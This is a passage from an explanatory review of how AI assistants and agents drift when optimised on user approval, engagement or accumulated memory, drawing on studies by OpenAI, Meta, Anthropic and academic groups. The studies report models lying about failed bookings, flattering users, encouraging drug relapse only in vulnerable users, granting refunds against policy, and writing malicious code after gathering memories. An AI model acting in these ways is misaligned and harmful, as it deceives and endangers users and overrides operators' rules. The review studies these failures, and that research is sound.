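$$I(Y;R)\le I(Y;S)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the travel assistant's confirmation page looks the same whether or not the ticket is valid. Customers are then equally likely to say thanks in both cases, and if 97% of all bookings are valid, so are 97% of the bookings that earn thanks. A perfect reader of thank-you messages could not improve on that figure, however many messages it received.

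This does less harm when the system is already good. A model that succeeds a fifth of the time and learns from the thanks of users who don't know whether it succeeded trains mostly on failures. The travel assistant would train mostly on valid bookings, so it would be in no danger of sudden collapse. But the thanks would not teach it to avoid the 3% of bookings that are invalid, and learning whatever else made customers more grateful could still lower the share that are valid.

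What customers can see may also lead them to approve of failures more often than successes. In conversations recorded before training, the third reader found approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but 6% of completed ones. The agent should refuse some airline requests, and a customer is probably more likely to thank an agent that breaks the airline's rules than one that follows them.

After 30 days of learning from reactions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had fallen from 23% to 4% on the whole exam. Runs that learned from the true outcome also fell, to 13%. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, which the model completed most often, and their retail and telecom scores dropped. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the model rose from 28% to 35% when it learned from outcomes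 and fell from 25% to 2% when it learned from customers' thanks. But the 0.6-billion-parameter model's airline and retail scores did not change when it learned from reactions, and it ended slightly above the runs that had learned from the true outcome.

All of these models were tiny by current standards, and all of the users were simulated. A large commercial model would succeed far more often at the start, and its users might be blunter or more polite than the simulated ones. The limit on what a user's reaction can reveal is the result most likely to carry over, because it does not depend on the model's size or on who the users are.

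### Asking again after the consequences

If customers cannot judge a result at the time, a company can ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea, which they call hindsight feedback, with assistants that advise shoppers. Each shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products whose features only the assistant can see. The shopper's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a product that meets it, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

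An immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and the assistant's words shape those expectations. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback measure

$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $U$ is the shopper's utility, $b$ is what the shopper believes after the conversation, and $P$ is a model of the world that does not depend on what the assistant said.

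Suppose that none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the assistant falsely recommends one, the shopper may be 90% sure that it is suitable, and expect a utility of 0.8 if it is and −1 if not. The expected utility is then 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62. An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, for a utility of 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. Once the shopper learns the truth, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer is still worth 0.

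Real consequences can take months to appear and may hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A large language model plays the shopper, a world model generates the outcome of the purchase, and the simulated shopper then compares two versions of the service. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, because the model had learned to make false claims about the products. With hindsight ratings, made after the simulated outcome, both rose. Another Llama model gave similar results on restaurant recommendations and advice about university courses.

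The curves for immediate ratings show the whole pattern of proxy drift, whereas Kongsilp's runs mainly show the fall in performance. Liang and colleagues also tested their trained models with 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of two assistants, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

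| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two assistants by asking customers right after the conversation would have found almost no difference, with the worse assistant very slightly ahead. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

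The participants had nothing of their own at stake, and the feedback used in training came from a simulated shopper. The method also needs a world model that contains the relevant facts. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do not encourage the assistant to mislead people, because the assistant's words cannot change those errors. But the errors still affect the ratings. If a travel assistant's world model omitted the fact that an airline rejects tickets with misspelled names, simulated customers with such tickets would board their flights and remain satisfied.

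Kongsilp suggests learning from what users later do, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, which would not require a simulator. A reply's courtesy does not affect whether a buyer returns an item, and a return can reflect a fault that the buyer could not see at first. But a return comes late and is hard to trace to a particular reply, and Kongsilp has not tested whether a model can learn from such signals over a long period.

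Feedback given in hindsight can also be incomplete. Participants in the human study who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not reflect whether the assistant had talked them out of a good product. Similarly, Composer's reward function did not account for edits that Composer never wrote. Liang and colleagues also ran simulations in which the evaluator received full information about the options. An ordinary business can seldom provide that, since a traveller who takes one flight does not find out how the others would have gone.

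## User approval and engagement as training signals

Customers who thank a travel assistant for an invalid ticket would change their minds if they could see the airline's records. Other users can understand a whole reply, rate it honestly within seconds, and still approve of something that misleads or harms them. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to shout at their sister may be pleased to hear that they weren't, even if that is unfair to her. Their thumbs-up accurately reflects their approval, but training on it still teaches the chatbot to take the user's side.

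### Approval of one-sided advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of sycophantic chatbots in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one, assigned at random. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues also report that participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality.

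Nobody established who was at fault in these conflicts, but random assignment should have made the two groups equally blameworthy on average, so the difference in their confidence came from the chatbot. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which is the information most likely to make a user think less of the replies.

Leading models already gave such replies often. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

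Ratings from a real product show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements on the user's behalf, or script personal decisions that the user ought to make. The most common severe signs were of distorted beliefs, and these appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and found that those with moderate or severe signs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

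Users gave ratings well below average when they had acted on Claude's help against their own values, and they often showed signs of regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then felt it wasn't really theirs. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, so a bad rating depended on the user noticing the harm. These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply.

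Reward models can also be based on something other than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit the worrying behaviour, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick from larger and larger sets. The share of replies showing the behaviour hardly changed. This reward model did not have the strong bias toward the behaviour that raw ratings would suggest, but it also provided little signal for training the policy to avoid it.

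### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-known case of user approval contributing to a bad update. It combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

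The new model did well on OpenAI's fixed test questions, and people in a small live trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched the update.

The live trial was less independent of training than it looked, because OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use. A model trained on ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, however else its behaviour has changed.

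The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is more certain about what happened than about why. It states as fact that the update added the ratings signal and that there was no release test for sycophancy. It "believes" that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and it calls its view that each change contributed an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a secondary reward can override the primary one when the two are added together.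 But the published account doesn't include the reward weights or a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the change the ratings caused.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a firmer explanation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. It reports that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It also reports that users in the trial were more likely to return to the new version daily, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees recalled that the team set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem.

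OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the restored version from late March. The company kept that version because returning to an earlier one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman's statement suggests drift over at least two updates, although OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy from one version to the next.

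OpenAI first promised to change how it used feedback so that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". A few days later it promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the live trial looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases offer a new version to volunteers first.

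### Sycophancy since the rollback

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card lists reduced sycophancy among the model's advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes OpenAI's figures. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. The commentary welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually produce flattery that users don't notice.

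In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, against its own standards, but they measure what the April live trial had left out.

Commercial pressure continued, and some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. That October, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year.

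There is less evidence about trends at other companies. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe signs of the problems that Sharma and colleagues studied became more common in rated Claude conversations. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new models, but it is not clear evidence that the models became worse. It was gradual, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to submit ratings.

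### A live test of training for hearts

OpenAI's update changed several things at once, but Meta published a cleaner test in which only the weight on user approval differed. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model for the Meta AI chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, scored by reward models trained on expert annotations. Another reward model predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart, and its weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

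| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. But the reward model scores every reply the policy tries, so its predictions can give this rare signal a large weight in training, and any mistakes in those predictions get the same weight.

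In one such mistake, the version with the highest weight began to say goodbye in the middle of conversations, sometimes turn after turn. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. This is causal Goodhart, since farewells accompany satisfying conversations without making them satisfying. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

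The prediction model also scored appropriate refusals too low and did poorly at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones. Training with it made the chatbot more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which lost little helpfulness. They recommend using predicted hearts to approve new models only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

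They had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation across users doesn't show that a chatbot can bring people back by getting them to give more hearts.

### Engagement as the goal

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts people see, faced this problem long before chatbots. Their developers have relied on clicks, views and likes because every visit produces them, while few people answer surveys about whether their time was well spent. YouTube's engineers found that ranking videos by clicks promoted misleading titles and thumbnails, and in 2012 the company began to favour watch time. But people can regret an hour spent watching, and YouTube later asked samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trained a model to predict the ratings everyone else would give.

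A survey gives people a moment to reflect, and predicted survey answers can cover as much as clicks do. But a survey still measures the viewer's own opinion, so it would miss a false belief that the viewer hasn't recognised, as Claude's ratings did.

Engagement was a declared goal for Meta's character chatbots, and Nie and colleagues set out to improve two measures of it. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user is active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among active users. Depth can mislead by itself. If five people use a chatbot for 60 minutes and five use it for 10 minutes, the average is 35 minutes. If the five light users leave, the average rises to 60. Breadth would fall, so the two measures are more useful together.

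Meta tested eight versions after the public launch, and all but version 12 raised engagement over the version then in use. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Before a live test, the team measured how often a reward model scored the new version's replies above the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% with the reward model trained on conversations with users, but only 43.7% with one trained on conversations with internal testers. In the live test, its breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model toward replies that the user-trained reward model scored highly but unreliably, as in extremal Goodhart.

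They now treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for about 60% and never more than 65%. Engagement recovered in the next three versions. The limit is based on few cases, only one of them a failure, but it is easy to apply and catches the problem before release. However, it can only detect replies that score well with the reward model without raising engagement, so a version that raised engagement in ways that harmed its users would pass.

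Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. In a separate experiment, the team removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in its training conversations. Correcting a reward does not remove habits that earlier versions left in those conversations.

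### Why Meta avoids training directly on user reactions

Version 12's main reward came from annotators' choices between replies. Nie and colleagues thought users' own reactions were even less suitable as a direct reward, for four reasons.

Feedback often comes late in an exchange. Users tend to give the final answer a thumbs-up but leave clarifying questions unrated, so the reward model learns to favour a long answer over a question that would have improved it. Thumbs-up ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, where people and chatbots exchange thanks and good wishes. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to favour flattery, a result Nie and colleagues compare to OpenAI's sycophancy problem. The same clustering explains the farewells in Han and colleagues' experiment.

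The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose users approve of 90% of the replies they rate in role-play and 60% in image generation. A reward model that only recognises the type of conversation can predict both rates correctly, even if it cannot distinguish good pictures from bad ones. If a reply moves the conversation toward role-play, the reward model may score it higher than other replies, and training would then favour changing the subject.

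The reward models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. A user who is already delighted may approve of a mediocre reply, and one who is already annoyed may dislike a good one.

More data of the same kind would not remove these biases, because they come from when and why people react. Meta therefore uses predicted reactions only to help select training examples. The biases can still affect the model, but Meta does not train it over thousands of steps to maximize predicted reactions, which would reward replies that exploit the biases.

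### Whether engagement means benefit

The case for using engagement is that people seldom keep returning to something useless. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Returning takes more effort than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a single flattering reply may not be enough to bring someone back.

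Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to apologise. OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Those with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, the heaviest users, so a company cannot treat heavy use as a sign that someone is doing well. The study does not show that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may simply turn to a chatbot more.

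The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and that the idea was set aside until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. A break reminder would probably lower any engagement measure that counts time, so a team that judged it on that measure would see only a drawback.

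Averages also hide rare harms. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A live trial with 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Even if a new version made all seven worse, the trial's average approval and engagement would barely change, and some of the seven might rate the new version highly.

### Manipulating the users who reward it

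Months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulation that training can single out such a minority (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each of several rounds, they retrained the Llama model on the simulated users' ratings of new conversations.

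In one setting, which closely resembles the travel assistant, users asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and the model learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for agreeing.

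Most people would not reward a model for encouraging harmful behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% did. They also gave the model some background on each user. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The background usually implied that vulnerable users were gullible or dependent, but the result also held when it did not.

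Some arithmetic explains why so small a share is enough. Let $f$ be the share of vulnerable users. Suppose a harmful reply earns $g$ more than an honest one from a vulnerable user and $h$ less from anyone else. A model that treats all users alike gains from harmful replies only if

$$fg-(1-f)h>0$$

With $f=0.02$ and $g=h=1$, the left side is −0.96, so training would favour honesty. But a model that can tell the users apart gives the harmful reply only to the vulnerable ones and gains $fg=0.02$, which is positive however small $f$ is. A smaller share of vulnerable users slows learning, because the harmful reply earns reward in fewer conversations, but targeting those users still earns the most.

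The harmful behaviour did not show up on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had a stronger model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which was harder for the stronger model to detect.

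Williams and colleagues included users who reward harmful replies in their simulation, so it shows that models can learn to find and exploit such people but doesn't measure how many there are. They acknowledge that one of their other settings was unrealistic, and they tested only models with up to 27 billion parameters. The case for taking the result seriously is stronger now than in 2024, because real users of Claude gave high ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs.

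Later experiments have tested how people respond to manipulation more than how training produces it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes one by Sabour and colleagues, in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Although the advisers got their objective from the experimenters rather than from feedback, the result supports a necessary step in the argument, that people can be manipulated and still give a good rating. In Han and colleagues' live test, a model did learn from real users' feedback, but it learned cheerfulness and early farewells, which are much milder than the behaviour in the simulation.

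### What user feedback is good for

A developer who ignored users and relied on annotators would make other mistakes. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements may not match everyday users' priorities. Across ten earlier versions of Meta AI, none trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average predicted chance of a heart had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users later gave hearts. The model was a good predictor of what users would like until training began to exploit it.

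Users also find failures that tests miss. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and complaints from ChatGPT users exposed the April update's failure within two days, after it had passed the company's tests and trial. Nie and colleagues learned from live conversations that their model often answered Hindi speakers in English. They trained it on corrected examples, which reduced the failure rate from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. Over the whole project, unnecessary refusals fell from more than 20% to less than 5%.

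In the Hindi case, the developers learned from users' conversations where to look for problems, then decided for themselves what a good reply would be. Complaints also tend to concern something specific, whereas a thumbs-up may reflect accuracy, charm or relief at the end of a long chat. But complaints are biased too, because people dislike appropriate refusals and unwelcome truths, so a developer who tried to eliminate all complaints would also produce a sycophantic model.

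Respect for users is another reason to listen to them. A company that overrules what people like must rely on its own view of what is good for them. Some users who found GPT-5 cold felt that they had lost a friend. Although Sharma and colleagues have doubts about short-term ratings, they write that an AI that substitutes its values for the user's risks disempowering the user, even if its intentions are good. They also acknowledge that high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Hindsight feedback could help a company distinguish such a wish from a momentary one.

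## Drift through memory and prompts, without retraining

A company can freeze a model's weights and still see its behaviour drift. What a language model writes depends on its weights and on the text it receives, and many agents now draw part of that text from their own past work. In the notation of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, such an agent's output is

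$$y=\pi_\theta([x;M(x)])$$

where $x$ is the new task, $M(x)$ is the set of memories that software retrieves for it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The square brackets mean that the model reads the task and the memories together. The weights stay fixed, but the memory grows after every job, so the same request can get a different answer in June than it got in May. Rewriting the agent's instructions can change its answers too. New instructions affect every task at once, while a memory affects only tasks similar enough to retrieve it.

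### How an agent can learn to break a refund rule

Suppose an online shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase. Its support agent has this rule in its instructions and at first follows it every time. After each conversation, software saves the complaint, what the agent did and the customer's rating from 1 to 5. When a new complaint arrives, the software retrieves the three most similar cases rated 4 or higher, so the agent can imitate what worked.

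Of the first 100 complaints, 60 arrive in time and end in a refund, and 90% of those customers give a 4 or 5. The other 40 arrive too late and end in a polite refusal, which only 10% of customers rate that highly. The agent has handled all 100 complaints correctly, but it can retrieve only the highly rated cases. Those are 54 refunds and 4 refusals, so 93% of its examples are refunds.

A customer then writes about a kettle that broke on day 45. The closest matches in memory are three cases of broken kettles, all ending in refunds and ratings of 5. The 30-day rule is still in the prompt, but so are these three cases, which show a different response to what looks like the same problem. If the agent gives a refund, the grateful customer rates it 5, and the memory now contains a successful refund on day 45. The next late complaint will match that case better than any earlier case. After a few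 more refunds like this, the agent may start to offer them to late customers who only asked about a repair.

This is proxy drift. Ratings rise while compliance with the refund rule falls, because the software chooses the agent's examples by rating, and ratings don't measure whether the refund was allowed. The change can also be more abrupt than in retraining, because a single retrieved case makes up a third of the examples the agent sees here, whereas one conversation among thousands barely changes a model's weights.

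A system that rewrites its own instructions could reach the same result in one step. If it reviewed the 36 low-rated refusals, it might add a line such as "offer a refund when a customer is upset about a faulty product", which would then apply to every customer.

### Refunds and reassurance

Shao and colleagues simulated a similar case. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model handled 100 rounds of customer service with a memory of its past cases, and the researchers tested it with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its rate of unsafe replies was stable until round 60, when it jumped. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The exact timing of the jump is unreliable because each test had only ten queries, but the logs fit the mechanism.

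They also wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model a history of past actions and feedback, followed by a request for which the most successful past action was wrong. In one medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had earned good feedback from earlier patients, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered the same to a new patient who had been shot.

Shao and colleagues use the term deployment-time reward hacking for when an agent follows a shortcut that its memory associates with success, against the interests of the user or the business. The seven models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, took the shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least. Without the memories, no model took the shortcut. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average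 to 51.4%.

The comparison with no memory shows that the histories caused the failures. But the researchers wrote those histories to make the shortcut look attractive, so the rates measure how readily models from 2025 imitated a misleading record, not how often an agent in real use would accumulate one.

In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, fix real software bugs for three rounds and save the strategies it found as memories. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code before it had any memories, and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

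As with forgetting, imagining a perfect judge helps to separate this from proxy drift. A perfect judge would have marked down the unreasonable refund, so a better rating system would help with the refunds. It would not help with the malicious code, because even a perfect judge would have had no reason to reject a sound strategy for fixing bugs. The coding agent's feedback was not at fault. Its notes about getting work done made it less cautious in general and readier to do whatever anyone asked.

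### Weights, tools and workflows

Memory was one of four routes to misevolution in the study, along with changes to a model's weights, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). When models trained on tasks they had generated, their safety scores declined gradually, without the sudden jump seen in the refund simulation.

The workflow experiment shows how a harmless-looking change can weaken safety. An automated search spent 20 rounds revising an agent's workflow to do better on short programming problems. The winning version wrote three solutions, then chose among them in a step that tended to favour more detailed ones. For a malicious request, a more detailed solution could be more harmful. The agent's refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Even perfect scoring of the programming problems could have selected the same workflow, so this, like the change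 in the bug-fixing strategies, was a loss of caution.

To test how agents make and reuse tools, Shao and colleagues gave each of eight models 25 pairs of tasks. An agent might first write a tool to unpack an archive, then use that tool on an archive designed to write files where it should not. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of pairs, either because the tool was insecure or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. An insecure tool is closer to the refund case, since it passes the first task but a perfect judge would have rejected it. Each tool was reused only once, so the test does not show that compliance falls from one revision to the next.

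### Memories of harmless work

Zhao and colleagues studied the loss of caution more closely. Their agents gathered memories only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and were then given harmful requests. On BrowserART, a set of harmful requests for agents that use a web browser, GPT-4o carried out 37% without memories and 50% with them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17% and 23%. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

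A longer prompt alone can make a model less reliable, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra descriptive instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the BrowserART requests, compared with 51% when it had a memory that it updated as it worked. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change. Retrieving more memories for each task made the agents even less safe, although every memory was harmless when read alone.

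The researchers also examined the cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the memory supplied a procedure, such as opening a container and placing something inside, and the agent followed it in a setting where it should have stopped. In other cases the memory only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let the agent complete a task it had previously tried and failed to do. On the household benchmark, format corrections accounted for 39% of all the safe-to-unsafe changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26% for GPT-4o. Part of the measured decline in safety therefore reflects greater competence, because the earlier agent had been willing to comply but unable to.

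In agents that kept adding memories, the rate of harmful actions rose early and stayed high, even in runs of more than 800 steps. Nothing in the process would have lowered the rate, since each harmless job added another example of carrying out a request.

Agents in real use also receive harmful requests, so in a further experiment the researchers mixed 50 into the work. When the memory kept GPT-4o's refusals, the rate of harmful actions rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. When the memory kept only cases where the agent had complied with harmful requests, safety fell further. A perfect judge would have deleted those memories, but it would have kept all the memories in the main experiments, so the main results are not evidence of proxy drift.

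### Feedback from easy problems

A third kind of failure occurs when the feedback is correct but comes only from easy work. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean that an agent stops following its training and starts following its recent rewards. They studied this in single agents and in groups.

The single agent solves mathematics problems by writing Python code or by reasoning alone. Writing code carries a penalty of 0.7 units, and reasoning alone carries a penalty of 0.2. A correct answer earns 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use code, one with GRPO and one with DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The agents then worked through rounds of easy problems with a record of their past choices and rewards,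 and the researchers measured how they handled 157 hard problems.

| Model | Used code on hard problems, at first | After five rounds | Accuracy, at first | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3 with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

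The trained behaviour eroded quickly. The GRPO version's use of code fell to 41.4% after one round. Both trained versions started more accurate than the untrained model and finished slightly less accurate.

Using code less often does not explain all of the lost accuracy. After one round, the DPO version still used code on 58.6% of hard problems, but its accuracy had already fallen to 52.9%. The longer prompt may have caused some of the loss; unlike Zhao and colleagues' experiment, this one did not control for length. With 157 problems, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

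The invented payoffs made skipping code the right choice on easy problems, where a correct answer nets 1.0 without code and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem worth 5, using code also deducts 0.5, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. But the sample prompt in the paper's appendix promises a reward of only 1.2 for a hard problem. With that reward, code would have to raise the chance of success by more than 42 points, so an agent that believed the prompt would often be right not to use code.

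A perfect judge would have given the same marks on the easy problems, so the result resembles the decline in mathematics in Meta's character model more than proxy drift. In both cases, a habit weakened because the recent work did not require it. The practical danger for a product is still similar, because an agent whose first hundred customers have simple requests may stop making checks that the next customer needs.

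In the group setting, eight copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model decide over three rounds whether to invest in a shared pool. If enough of them invest, everyone's capital grows by 20%. Otherwise, the investors lose 20% and the others keep what they had. Han and colleagues call investing "collusion" and trained the model not to do it. When four investors were enough, the models initially invested 76.8% of the time without this training, 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO.

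When two or four investors were enough for success, the share of agents investing rose over the rounds. In one game with GRPO-trained agents, five invested in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight investors, early failures drove the share down, often almost to zero.

These payoffs are even more artificial. The agents' prompt, which doesn't mention collusion, instructs them to maximise their final capital. A successful investment makes everyone richer at nobody's expense. The game shows that a few good results can override a trained preference, but the agents that invested were following their instructions and broke no real constraint.

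Training did keep agents in role in another group experiment. Agents negotiated over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit, with some playing bar owners who wanted it higher and others playing residents who wanted it lower. Over six rounds, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 without this training increasingly made proposals that went against their own side or left the number unchanged. A version of Qwen3 trained with DPO to stay in role rarely made such proposals throughout the negotiation.

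### Tracing a failure to a revision

An agent that fails after revising itself might also have failed without the revisions. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of self-revision by pairing each self-revising agent with one that uses the same model but cannot revise itself. Both act as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and other files. The self-revising agent first works through practice tasks, and in each run it may change only its standing instructions, only its handling of memory or only its tools. It receives feedback on whether it completed each practice task, but never on whether it acted safely. The researchers then stop further revisions and test both agents on new tasks, all of which can be completed safely.

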